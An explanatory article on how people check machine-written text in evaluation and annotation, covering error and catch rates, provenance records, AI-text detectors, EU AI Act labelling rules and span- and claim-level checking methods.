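# Human Verification of AI-Generated Text in Evaluation and Annotation

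## What human verification of machine-written text involves

In human verification of machine-written text, a person checks something that a language model wrote, such as an answer to an exam question, a category label for a news article, a summary of a medical visit or a draft of a new test question. The person compares the text with a source, redoes a calculation or draws on expert knowledge, and decides whether the text is correct. Researchers use human verification in evaluation, where someone has to grade a model's answers to test what it can do, and in annotation, where they label data that others use for counting, training or testing. People used to write the grades and labels themselves, but now a model often writes them first and people check them. *CALICO* (2026) notes in a survey of annotation tools that Label Studio, Prodigy and similar tools support this order of work. "Reviewer"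 is the general word for the person who checks, whether a crowdworker, a hired annotator or a professor of mathematics.

### One item, from draft to reference label

For example, a research group building a reading test on medical papers might give a model the report of a drug trial that enrolled 240 patients, of whom 212 finished, and ask how many finished. The model might answer, "The trial followed 240 patients to completion." This sentence is grammatical and on topic, and its number appears in the report, but it is wrong because 240 is the number of patients who enrolled.

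The group first records where the sentence came from. This provenance record includes the model's name and version, the instruction it received and the source document. The group later adds who checked the sentence and what they checked it for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep full logs together with the model version, provider and settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without those details.

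Then a person or a piece of software decides whether anyone will check the sentence. A small project can check everything. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had two models tag 257 research papers with the concerns each paper raised and sent disagreements to another model. They then went through all 257 papers themselves, looking for unsupported tags and concerns the models had missed. Larger projects check only a part. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model labels the items, a verifier (software that estimates whether each label is right) scores them, and people redo a subset chosen by score. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of chatbot output, people checked about 15% of the outputs, chosen for low classifier confidence or odd shifts in the distribution of labels, and the rest kept their automated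 labels.

The sentence about 240 patients could get through at this point even if no reviewer made a mistake. A format check, like the parser in the labelling system *Goldsmith* (2026), looks for the right fields and permitted labels, so a false statement in the right field passes. A verifier might also give the sentence a high score. If selection sends 60% of the wrong items to a reviewer, and the reviewer catches half of those, the project catches 30% of the wrong items.

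If the sentence reaches a reviewer, she gets the text, an instruction sheet and, ideally, the trial report. She can accept, correct or reject the sentence. *FlowMind* (2026) instructed reviewers to repair unclear wording without changing the intent and to reject anything ambiguous or inconsistent, and kept only items with unanimous approval in the dataset. Some organisations also review the annotators' work for quality, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does in its ARIA programme.

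How strongly an "accept" supports a label depends partly on whether the reviewer started with that label, because approving a proposed label is easier than arriving at it independently. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), which examines how models plan sequences of tool calls, three people each reviewed 60 labels from an OpenAI model and confirmed every one. The paper rightly calls this unanimous confirmation rather than agreement between independent annotators, since nobody had labelled the cases blind.

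If the group only wants a grade, the verdict counts toward the model's score. Otherwise, the accepted text may become a reference label (also called a gold label), the answer that counts as correct when anyone scores a model on that item. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people with mathematical training graded model-written solutions step by step, and other people reviewed the grades in several rounds. The resulting verdicts became the labels of a benchmark (a standard test) for systems that check mathematics.

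### What a wrong acceptance does later

If the reviewer accepts "240 patients" when grading, the model gets one point it did not earn. This changes the average slightly and does little other harm.

A wrong reference label does more damage, because every later model that reads the report properly and answers 212 loses the point, while every model that repeats the original mistake gains it. If 3% of the items have wrong references, a model that answers everything correctly scores only 97%, and a model that shares the errors can score higher. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* contains a possible case. A model's plan put a conversion tool between a rainfall forecast and a flood-depth prediction, which did not match the reference. The paper treats the mismatch as a possible inconsistency in the reference instead of counting it against the model. Somebody had to read the task closely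 to see that, because an automatic score would have recorded only a failure.

An accepted error can also spread. In *Goldsmith*, labels that pass review can be shown to the model as references when it labels later items, so the model could imitate a wrong one. Automated graders carry a similar risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating them against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sensible, but if the human judgements contain errors, a grader that makes the same errors will score better.

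These problems predate language models. Dhar and colleagues reviewed work from 1981 to 2024 and list 22 recurring concerns, including "gold standard validity", or whether the reference annotations should count as the truth.

### "Is it right?" and "Did a machine write it?"

Whether a text is correct and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions, but people easily confuse them, perhaps because "verifying" a text can mean checking either. Here, verification means only checking whether the text is correct. A tired research assistant could wrongly write that 240 patients finished a trial, and a model could correctly write 212. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-generated disinformation, participants judged the origin and the truth of the same texts separately.

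Factual errors are poor evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) concluded that factual accuracy alone is not a reliable signal for identifying machine-written peer reviews. Text from either source may contain few errors simply because it makes few specific claims.

Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text does not establish whether it is correct. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) says that information about where content came from may contribute to trustworthiness but does not guarantee it. According to C2PA (2025), the standards body behind Content Credentials (a tamper-evident record of a file's history), a valid credential means that the provenance data are well formed, have not been tampered with, and come from a trusted signer. It does not mean that the data are true, and fact-checking is a separate task. *Is it Cake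 or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise machine-made content, says that methods and results need the same scrutiny however the text was produced.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to labelling duties that have applied since August 2026, including a duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Media companies that sign the code can rely on an exception to disclosure by applying their existing review and editorial procedures (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). A reader who sees no label therefore cannot tell whether a person wrote the text or how well it was reviewed.

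### Terms for errors and for catching them

Three rates describe a round of review. The error rate, *q*, is the share of items that are wrong before review. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. In medical testing, *d* is called the sensitivity and 1 − *f* the specificity. An escaped error is one that remains after review.

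For longer texts, the catch rate depends on whether one counts flawed items or individual errors. If a summary contains three errors and the reviewer flags one, her catch rate is 100% for items but 33% for errors. The other two errors remain unless whoever repairs the summary finds them.

Errors in machine-written text can be errors of commission, where the text states something false or unsupported, or errors of omission, where something that should be there is missing. The annotation instructions in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) rule out invented facts, unwarranted generalisations, and the omission of a main fact when its absence distorts the meaning. An example of an unwarranted generalisation is writing that "people" fainted after a vaccination when the source reports that one named man did. A reviewer can catch this by checking the model's sentence against the source.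 To find an omitted fact, she has to start from the source, because the text has no sentence to check.

A planted error is an error that someone puts into the material on purpose to measure the catch rate. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research manuscripts. In one, for instance, the results reported a 2.25-fold speed-up, but the altered abstract claimed 2.5. The reviewers in that experiment were language models, but the method works the same way with people. Whoever planted the errors knows how many there are and can count how many the reviewers flag.

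Unprompted detection is finding an error of a kind that the instructions did not name. For example, a reviewer told to check patient numbers might notice that a sentence names the wrong drug. Unprompted detection matters because nobody can list every possible error beforehand. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in clinical notes drafted by software known as AI scribes. It deliberately did not look for mistakes in drug and code terminology or for biased and stigmatising language, and says of these errors that "they are not measured and are not zero". Any catch rate also means little until one knows which kinds of error it covers, because a reviewer may catch 90% of the wrong numbers and hardly any of the missing warnings.

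### How many errors are left after review

A reader of the finished dataset sees only the accepted items, and wants to know what share of them is wrong. The three rates are enough to work this out. Of all items, a share *q* is wrong, and the reviewer accepts 1 − *d* of those, which gives *q*(1 − *d*) wrong and accepted. A share 1 − *q* is correct, and the reviewer accepts 1 − *f* of those. The share of accepted items that are still wrong is therefore

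$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A model writes 1,000 answers, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The share of wrong answers is 10% in the left column of figures and 1% in the right.

| | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer flags | 50 | 5 |
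| Errors that escape | 50 | 5 |
| Correct answers the reviewer flags | 90 | 99 |
| Answers the reviewer accepts | 860 | 896 |
| Share of accepted answers still wrong | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 50 of 140 (36%) | 5 of 104 (5%) |

At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer removes half of the errors, but the share of wrong answers falls only to 5.8% because the 90 false alarms remove correct answers from the accepted pile. If the team repairs the flagged answers properly and puts them back, 50 errors remain among 1,000 answers, or 5%. When *d* equals *f*, as it does when someone flags answers at random, the formula reduces to *q*, and the accepted pile has the same error rate as the original.

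At an error rate of 1%, the accepted text contains far fewer errors, but only 5 of the reviewer's 104 flags are real, so whoever follows them up will find nothing wrong about 95% of the time. The table's figures also depend on her still catching half of the errors, which is optimistic if attention drops as errors become rare.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for software that selects answers for review: *q*(1 − *d*) divided by the share of answers left unflagged. The formula shows why results from different datasets are not directly comparable. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% without changing the number of flags lowers the share of wrong answers among those accepted by about 1.2 percentage points at the 10% error rate, but by only about 0.1 points at the 1% rate.

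In practice the team does not know *q* or *d* and sees only the flags. Suppose it sees 140 flags on 1,000 answers, as in the left column, and the false-alarm rate is again 10%. An error rate of 5% with a catch rate of 90% would also produce 140 flags, with only 5 errors missed. An error rate of 20% with a catch rate of 30% would produce the same number of flags, but with 140 errors missed. Following up every flag would reveal 45 real errors in the first case and 60 in the second, so the worse review might even look more productive. To learn what the reviewer missed, the team needs information from outside the review, such as planted errors or a second, independent check of the accepted items.

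## Marking machine-written text so that it can be checked later

An auditor who rechecks accepted items needs to know which of them a model wrote and what the first reviewer checked. Suppose she opens the reading test on medical papers a year later and finds a summary that names the wrong side effect. The reviewer may have checked that sentence and missed the mistake, or may have been told to check only the numbers. Or someone may have introduced the mistake later while tidying the wording. The team would respond differently in each case, but can't tell from the summary alone which one happened.

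### The provenance record, field by field

The first fields record how the text was produced. An auditor who notices a repeated mistake, such as reporting all enrolled patients as having finished the trial, can use the model's name and version to find every other item from that model. The date matters because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. The prompt is needed to judge completeness, since a summary that omits side effects is incomplete only if the prompt asked for them. The source documents need a version too, because a journal may correct a trial report after the text is generated.

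The remaining fields record which spans a model wrote, who reviewed them, and what the reviewer checked, changed and left unchecked. Software can fill in most of the first group when it calls the model, but only the reviewer knows what she checked. Recording what she left unchecked prevents a common misreading. Without it, an auditor who finds no mention of side effects in a record cannot tell whether the reviewer found them correct or never looked.

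The record below is invented. The model's draft read, "The trial followed 240 patients to completion. The most common side effect was headache."

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Summary 417, version 2 (version 1 is the model's draft) |
| Model and version | Model A, release of 3 March 2026, temperature 0 |
| Prompt | "Give the patient numbers and the main side effect in two sentences." |
| Date | 14 April 2026 |
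| Source documents | Trial report, PDF of 2 February 2026, without its appendix |
| Machine-written spans | All of sentence 2; parts of sentence 1 |
| Reviewer | R12, research assistant with clinical training, 16 April 2026 |
| Checked | Every number, against the report's table of patient flow |
| Changed | "followed 240 patients to completion" to "enrolled 240 patients, of whom 212 finished" |
| Left unchecked | The side effect; whether the summary omits anything important |

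An auditor with this record would start with the headache sentence, which nobody has compared with the report. If "headache" is wrong, it is an escaped error, but it doesn't measure how well R12 catches wrong numbers. The auditor also needs version 1, because nobody can work out from the corrected text alone how many items were wrong before review.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, recommend documenting several of the same things for whole datasets. Their DataRubrics framework covers whether people or models produced the data, what expertise the annotators had, which prompts the creators used, and whether an expert or a machine did the quality assurance. This information helps someone decide whether to use a dataset, but an auditor also needs marks inside the dataset to find the 300 items that nobody reviewed.

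### Marking an item, a span or a claim

A team can mark a whole item as machine-written, mark only the spans that a model wrote, or link each claim to the passage that supports it. Finer marking takes more work. If linking a claim takes 30 seconds, linking every claim in 1,000 summaries with eight claims each would take about 67 hours.

| Mark on | Effort | What an auditor can do with it | What she still cannot see |
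|---|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 1,000 entries, which software can write by itself | Sample the machine-written items; compare error rates between models or reviewers | Which sentences came from the model |
| Span | Little, if everyone edits in one tool that saves versions; a lot by hand | Separate the model's mistakes from the editor's | Whether the source supports a sentence |
| Single claim | 8,000 links, or about 67 hours | Open the passage behind each claim; count the claims nobody checked | Anything the text leaves out |

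No mark can show what a text leaves out, so the item's record still has to state whether the reviewer looked for omissions. Links from claims to sources can also be wrong, particularly if the model supplied them, since models sometimes cite works that do not exist.

For most projects it probably makes sense to mark every item, save every version, and keep claim links for text that will become a reference label. Linking claims adds four minutes per summary (eight claims at 30 seconds each), which is easier to justify for reference labels because a wrong label does more damage than a wrong grade.

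### How marks get lost

A provenance record is usually stored alongside the text, in a file's metadata or a database row, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into a spreadsheet. Some providers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which survives copying. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark, and software needs a fair number of words to detect it, so a one-word category label is far too short to carry one. A team can also store every model output and search the store when an unmarked text turns up, which works until editing has changed too many of the words.

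Editing causes a different problem. Suppose a model drafts a summary, a reviewer rewrites half of it, and an editor asks a second model to shorten the result. Neither "yes" nor "no" accurately answers whether that text is AI-generated. Winata and colleagues make this complaint about conference checklists, whose yes-or-no questions don't account for datasets that people annotated with a model's help. The second model could also introduce an error, such as shortening "enrolled 240 patients, of whom 212 finished" to "240 patients finished", and the record would still carry the reviewer's name. A review covers only the version that the reviewer read, so the record should name that version.

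Sometimes text goes unmarked because the writer does not admit to using a model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West reported that crowdworkers widely used language models for tasks that asked them to produce text. Models and workers' habits have changed since then, so a project that needs a usage rate should measure it among its own workers.

Undisclosed use of a model is worse than a blank field, because the text is recorded as human-written and an auditor looking for machine-written items will skip it. It also spoils comparisons. If a project pays people for summaries to compare with a model's, and some of them paste in that model's output, the project is partly comparing the model with itself. Similarly, if two reviewers hand their checking to the same model, they will tend to agree, and the team may take their agreement as evidence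 that the labels are right.

People can misjudge where text came from even when they have its documentation. To test DataRubrics, Winata and colleagues had experts annotate 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2024. One expert filled in the rubric for each paper, and a second checked and corrected it. The researchers then re-annotated 100 data points with the help of output from GPT-4.1 mini and found that 26% of the annotations were still wrong. A substantial portion of the errors came from labeling human-written annotations as model-generated.

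If those 100 points were a random sample, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 18% and 35%. The figure is also weaker because a model helped decide what counted as an error, and the paper reports similar confusions in the model's own annotations. Still, the experts were specialists who had the full papers, and a colleague checked their work. Winata and colleagues think that people overlook fine details and that authors should describe their annotations more clearly. Both explanations seem right to me, but a dataset's creators can fix only the second, by recording each item's origin when they create it.

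### Recovering a missing mark

If the record is gone, someone can still try to infer from the writing whether a model produced it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people do this. They collected 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from American publications and had models write a counterpart to each, with the same title and subtitle. Annotators read the 300 articles in five batches of 60. They marked each article as human- or machine-written, rated their confidence and explained their decision, without being told which answers were wrong.

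Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, read only the first batch. They recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled about half of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. They were still confident, at 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used models for writing did far better, with a majority vote that was wrong on one article out of 300. Their vote stayed accurate when the researchers had the models paraphrase the text or disguise it as human.

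The five readers behind the vote differed widely in accuracy. One caught only 59% of the machine-written articles overall, and none of the 30 that OpenAI's o1-Pro had written with instructions to sound human. Another wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles. A project that hires only one experienced reader could get someone with either weakness. Hiring five costs more, at $865 each for the whole set, or about $14 per article for all five. The group was also small, and the researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the best performer in the first round.

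The experts relied heavily on formulaic structure and on words that models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". These patterns were found in models from 2024, and newer models may have others. A reader who knows only the words that one model overuses can also misjudge text from another. One expert who relied heavily on such words and had never used Claude identified only 80% of its articles as machine-written, although three others who were also new to Claude identified nearly all of them.

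Automated detectors are cheaper. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited four of them at the University of Chicago. They took 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had each of four AI models write matching versions. A detector scores a text, and the user picks a threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas first chose the best threshold for each detector and genre.

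With those thresholds, the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the machine-written ones. GPTZero's worst figures were 2.4% and 7%. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, was too inaccurate to be useful, wrongly flagging between 31% and 78% of the human passages depending on the genre.

These results overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. A user with unmarked text cannot do that. When Jabarian and Imas instead set every threshold to 0.5, the detector OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most 4.4% in any genre after tuning. Pangram's results changed much less. Jabarian and Imas suggest that users set a "policy cap", a limit on the share of human texts that a detector may wrongly flag, adjust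 each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compare how much machine-written text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected machine-written text reliably.

Short machine-written texts are harder to detect. GPTZero missed 44% of news passages under 50 words written by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%, although these rates are based on only a handful of passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some short passages. Rewording also makes detection harder. After a tool called StealthGPT reworded the machine-written passages, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

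Even at these error rates, most of the workers a detector flags for undisclosed use can be honest if few workers used a model. Suppose 1,000 crowdworkers each submit a text of about 80 words, and GPTZero performs as it did on Amazon reviews of that length, wrongly flagging 2.4% of human texts and catching 95% of Claude Opus 4's. If 100 workers used a model, the detector flags 95 of them and about 22 honest workers. If only 10 did, it flags nine or ten of them and about 24 honest workers, so roughly seven in ten flags are false.

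The same flags are more useful for estimating how common model use is. If *s* is the share of texts that the detector flags, *t* the share of machine-written texts it catches and *u* the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then the share of texts that a model wrote is

$$p=\frac{s-u}{t-u}$$

In the first case the detector flags 11.6% of the texts, which gives (0.116 − 0.024) / (0.95 − 0.024), or about 10%. This calculation gives the correct rate without accusing any individual. It works only if *t* and *u* are accurate for the project's own texts, so the project should measure them on texts whose origin it knows.

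Neither study shows how to handle mixed text, since each passage came either from a person or from a model. Jabarian and Imas hope that future detectors will show at what stage of writing someone used a model. For now, a detector cannot recover a missing "machine-written spans" field or the reviewer's name.

### What an "AI-generated" label does to ratings

Keeping a record of the origin does not mean that everyone should see it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed crowdworkers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which was better. The texts were rewordings of Wikipedia introductions, news summaries or persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no origin labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped ones. Each condition had 600 pairs per type of text, with three votes on each pair. The scores convert into these shares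 of votes for the text that a person had actually written:

| Labels | Rewording | Summary | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| Correct | 65% | 61% | 64% |
| Swapped | 32% | 24% | 32% |

The workers only slightly favoured the model's text when neither text was labelled, but when labels were added, they favoured whichever text was labelled "Human Generated". The texts were the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the change. The effect is large enough to reverse the result of an evaluation that compares a model's writing with a person's.

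For that kind of rating, the team should record the text's origin and hide it from the rater until she has voted. However, Zhu and colleagues measured preference, and a person who dislikes a text does not necessarily check it more carefully. Experiments that tell annotators when a text is AI-generated can better show whether a label helps them find errors.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

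Article 50 puts separate duties on providers, who offer AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the article that providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read and make available a way to detect the mark. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

The required mark only has to show that a text is AI-generated or manipulated. Providers need not keep a history of where the text came from and how it changed. The European Commission also excludes source code and short outputs such as single words and data labels. If a research group uses a model to label 10,000 news articles by topic, none of the labels has to be marked, so the group has to keep its own record of which labels the model produced.

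Deployers have to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. An example is an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, posted on a newspaper's website. Internal documents do not count as published. The duty probably doesn't cover benchmark questions either, since people publish them to test models.

A deployer can leave the label off if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission interprets both conditions fairly strictly. People with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or letting another AI system do the review does not qualify. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must be legally responsible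 for the publication, and the public must be able to identify and contact them. The exception lapses if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review.

That last rule deals with the shortened sentence about 240 patients, and it gives publishers a good reason to record which version a reviewer approved. But the exception depends on what reviewers do and doesn't require them to catch a minimum share of errors, so an editor could check the facts in good faith, miss half of the errors and still publish without a label.

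The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add marks and detection. Deployers do not have to label texts they published before August, but they must label older texts that they publish now. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

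According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final code of practice dates from 10 June 2026. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that providers who sign promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, and that deployers who sign promise to have policies for human review or editorial control before publication. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, confirmed the code as adequate in July. Signatories can therefore use it to show compliance, while others must show that their own measures are sufficient.

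The guidelines took longer to take effect. When the European Commission (2026) put forward the text on 20 July, it said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. The duties did not depend on adoption, because they come from the Act itself.

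## How a reviewer checks a text

A reviewer can rate a text as a whole, mark the words that are wrong, or split the text into single claims and check each one. An invented summary of the drug trial shows how the results differ:

> The trial followed 240 patients to completion. After 12 weeks, blood pressure had fallen by 8 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. The most common side effect was headache. Doctors now widely prescribe the drug.

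The summary gives the wrong patient numbers. According to the trial report, 240 patients enrolled and 212 finished. The report confirms the summary's statements about blood pressure and headaches, but has no information to confirm its statement about how widely doctors prescribe the drug. The summary also has a serious omission, since it leaves out the three patients on the drug who fainted and went to hospital.

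### One rating for the whole text

In machine translation, reviewers often rate a text from 0 to 100 after comparing it with the source. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) gave annotators a scale on which 33 means significant parts of the meaning are missing, 66 means most of the meaning is kept, and 100 means the meaning and grammar are perfect.

A reviewer might give the trial summary a score of 60 after weighing the hospital cases more heavily than a clumsy phrase. Another reviewer who noticed none of the errors and merely disliked the style could also give it 60. An auditor can't tell these two reviews apart from the score alone, and whoever repairs the summary has to find the errors again.

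### Marking error spans

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also from machine translation, asks for more detail. The reviewer highlights each stretch of words that contains an error, rates the error as minor or major, and picks a category and subcategory. The usual formula then turns the marks into a score:

$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

MQM's categories, such as mistranslation, don't suit a summary. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had people check short texts that models had written from weather, phone and football data. The study's categories were contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other.

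With those categories, the reviewer would mark "followed 240 patients to completion" as contradictory and the sentence about prescriptions as not checkable. She could also mark the headache sentence as misleading, because a reader told only about headaches will think the drug is milder than it is. If she rates all three errors as major, the summary scores −15. A text twice as long with the same error density would score −30, so scores can be compared fairly only between texts of similar length.

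Error Span Annotation (ESA), by Kocmi and colleagues, is a simpler version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The reviewer marks each error span and its severity, but not its category, and then rates the whole text from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. Leaving out categories saves time, but an auditor who wants to separate false statements from poor style has to classify the marks later.

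The final rating can reflect errors that the reviewer didn't mark. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases, but they gave the damaged version a lower rating than the original in 86%. Some of the gap between these figures is due to chance, since two unrelated ratings would fall in that order about half the time. Still, reviewers may leave a passage unmarked even when they don't think it is correct.

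### Checking one claim at a time

In *FActScore*, the best-known version of claim-by-claim checking, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. They found whole sentences too coarse to check because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators therefore split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, starting from a model's proposed split. Other annotators labelled every statement as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports.

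A reviewer could split the trial summary into six claims:

- 240 patients finished the trial: contradicted
- Blood pressure fell more on the drug than on placebo: supported
- The difference was 8 mmHg: supported
- The difference was measured after 12 weeks: supported
- Headache was the most common side effect: supported
- Doctors now widely prescribe the drug: not checkable

The summary scores four out of six, or 67%. The score depends partly on how the reviewer splits the text into claims. If she turns the first claim into "240 patients took part" and "all of them finished", the same summary scores five out of seven, or 71%. A summary that contained only the headache sentence would score 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (how much of what the text states is right) but not recall (how much of what it should state is there).

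They also assume that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is the hardest to accept for the trial summary, because it gives the number of patients who finished the same weight as the 12 weeks. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a successor that runs the procedure with open-source models, keeps the same two steps and assumptions.

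FActScore's "not supported" label covers both false claims and claims that the source does not mention. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims with this label from the search tool PerplexityAI. For 13 of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. Another seven were missing from the relevant page, which probably would have mentioned them if they were true, and three were annotators' mistakes. Separate labels for "contradicted" and "not checkable" are useful because a reviewer can correct a contradicted claim from the source, but has to find another source for an uncheckable one or delete it.

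The procedures give these results for the trial summary:

| | One rating | Error spans | Single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "240 patients to completion" | Lowers the rating, if noticed | Contradictory | Contradicted |
| "Doctors now widely prescribe the drug" | Lowers the rating, if noticed | Not checkable | Not checkable |
| Hospital cases left out | Lowers the rating, if noticed | Headache sentence misleading, if noticed | No claim to judge |
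| Result | 60 out of 100 | −15 | 4 of 6 supported |

### How far reviewers agree on error spans

Two reviewers often mark different words, so span marking is less precise than it looks in the table. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) measured this in *Real-World Summarization*, using short promotional lines that a model had written about hotels. Two crowdworkers compared each of 496 lines with the hotel's description and marked anything incorrect, misleading or not checkable. The overlap between their marks, measured as F1, can range from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (exactly the same words). It was 0.34 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When marks counted as matching only if both workers had also chosen the same error type, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

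These crowdworkers were not trained annotators, and only 24% passed the attention checks. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 60 spans that the crowdworkers had marked as errors and found that 32 contained no error.

Professionals don't agree closely either. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), the overlap between two professional translators who regularly mark errors was 0.31 to 0.35. This doesn't show that they are as unreliable as the crowdworkers, because the task was different and the score gave only half credit when two people disagreed on severity. Kasner and colleagues agreed somewhat more closely, at 0.44, when seven of them marked the same 12 texts using guidelines they had written themselves.

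Some of the low overlap arises because reviewers start and stop highlighting in different places. As *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, annotators decide both whether a span exists and where its boundaries are. Suppose one reviewer of the trial summary marks only "240" and another marks "followed 240 patients to completion". Both found the same error, but they share only 3 of 35 characters, which gives a character-level F1 of 0.16. Now suppose both mark the longer phrase, but only one also marks the erroneous sentence about prescriptions. Their F1 is 0.65. A harmless difference in highlighting can therefore lower the score far more than a missed error does.

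Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. The hotel project accepted subjective phrases such as "a local gem", but a strict reader could call them uncheckable. Two careful reviewers of the trial summary might disagree on whether the headache sentence is misleading.

An overlap score can't separate these causes, but a second pass helps. Riley and colleagues gave translators existing marks, either their own or another translator's, without saying whose they were. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The ranges below cover two language pairs, and every figure is a percentage of the original marks.

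| | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Missed errors seem to be the largest problem, since translators found many new errors even in texts they had already marked. The table probably understates the other causes, because a translator has little reason to move a colleague's boundary that is roughly right, and some translators kept marks they should have deleted. When Riley and colleagues inserted false marks, translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. After the second pass, the overlap between separate groups of translators rose only to between 0.36 and 0.39.

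Agreement on single claims is much higher. Two of FActScore's annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. Guessing in proportion to the labels would have produced roughly 39% to 55% agreement. Their task was easier because someone had already split the text into claims and both judged the same list, so these figures don't show whether two people would have split the text the same way.

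### Why omissions are harder to check

An omission leaves the reviewer no sentence to look up. If a trial summary omits the fact that three patients went to hospital, a reviewer could read it repeatedly without learning this. Reading alone reveals an omission only when the text shows that something is missing, for instance by announcing three side effects and naming only two.

Omissions are easier to catch in translation, because almost everything in the source should reappear. The reviewer can go through the source phrase by phrase, and ESA has a special tag for missing content. A summary is supposed to leave out most of its source, so the reviewer also has to decide what should have been included. Kasner and colleagues say that span annotation is not well suited to omissions and recommend combining it with other methods.

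Omissions are common enough that reviewers should check for them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians read 147 machine-written summaries of patient records and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but nothing in an AI-generated legal draft points to a controlling case (one the court has to follow) that the model missed. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that the lawyer can find such a case only by redoing the model's work, so reviewing the output cannot fulfil the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

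A lawyer checking a brief drafted by a model has to do more than read it, but she doesn't have to write it again. She can search for controlling cases on the legal question herself and compare them with the cases in the draft. That may still be a lot of work, but it is only part of what the model did.

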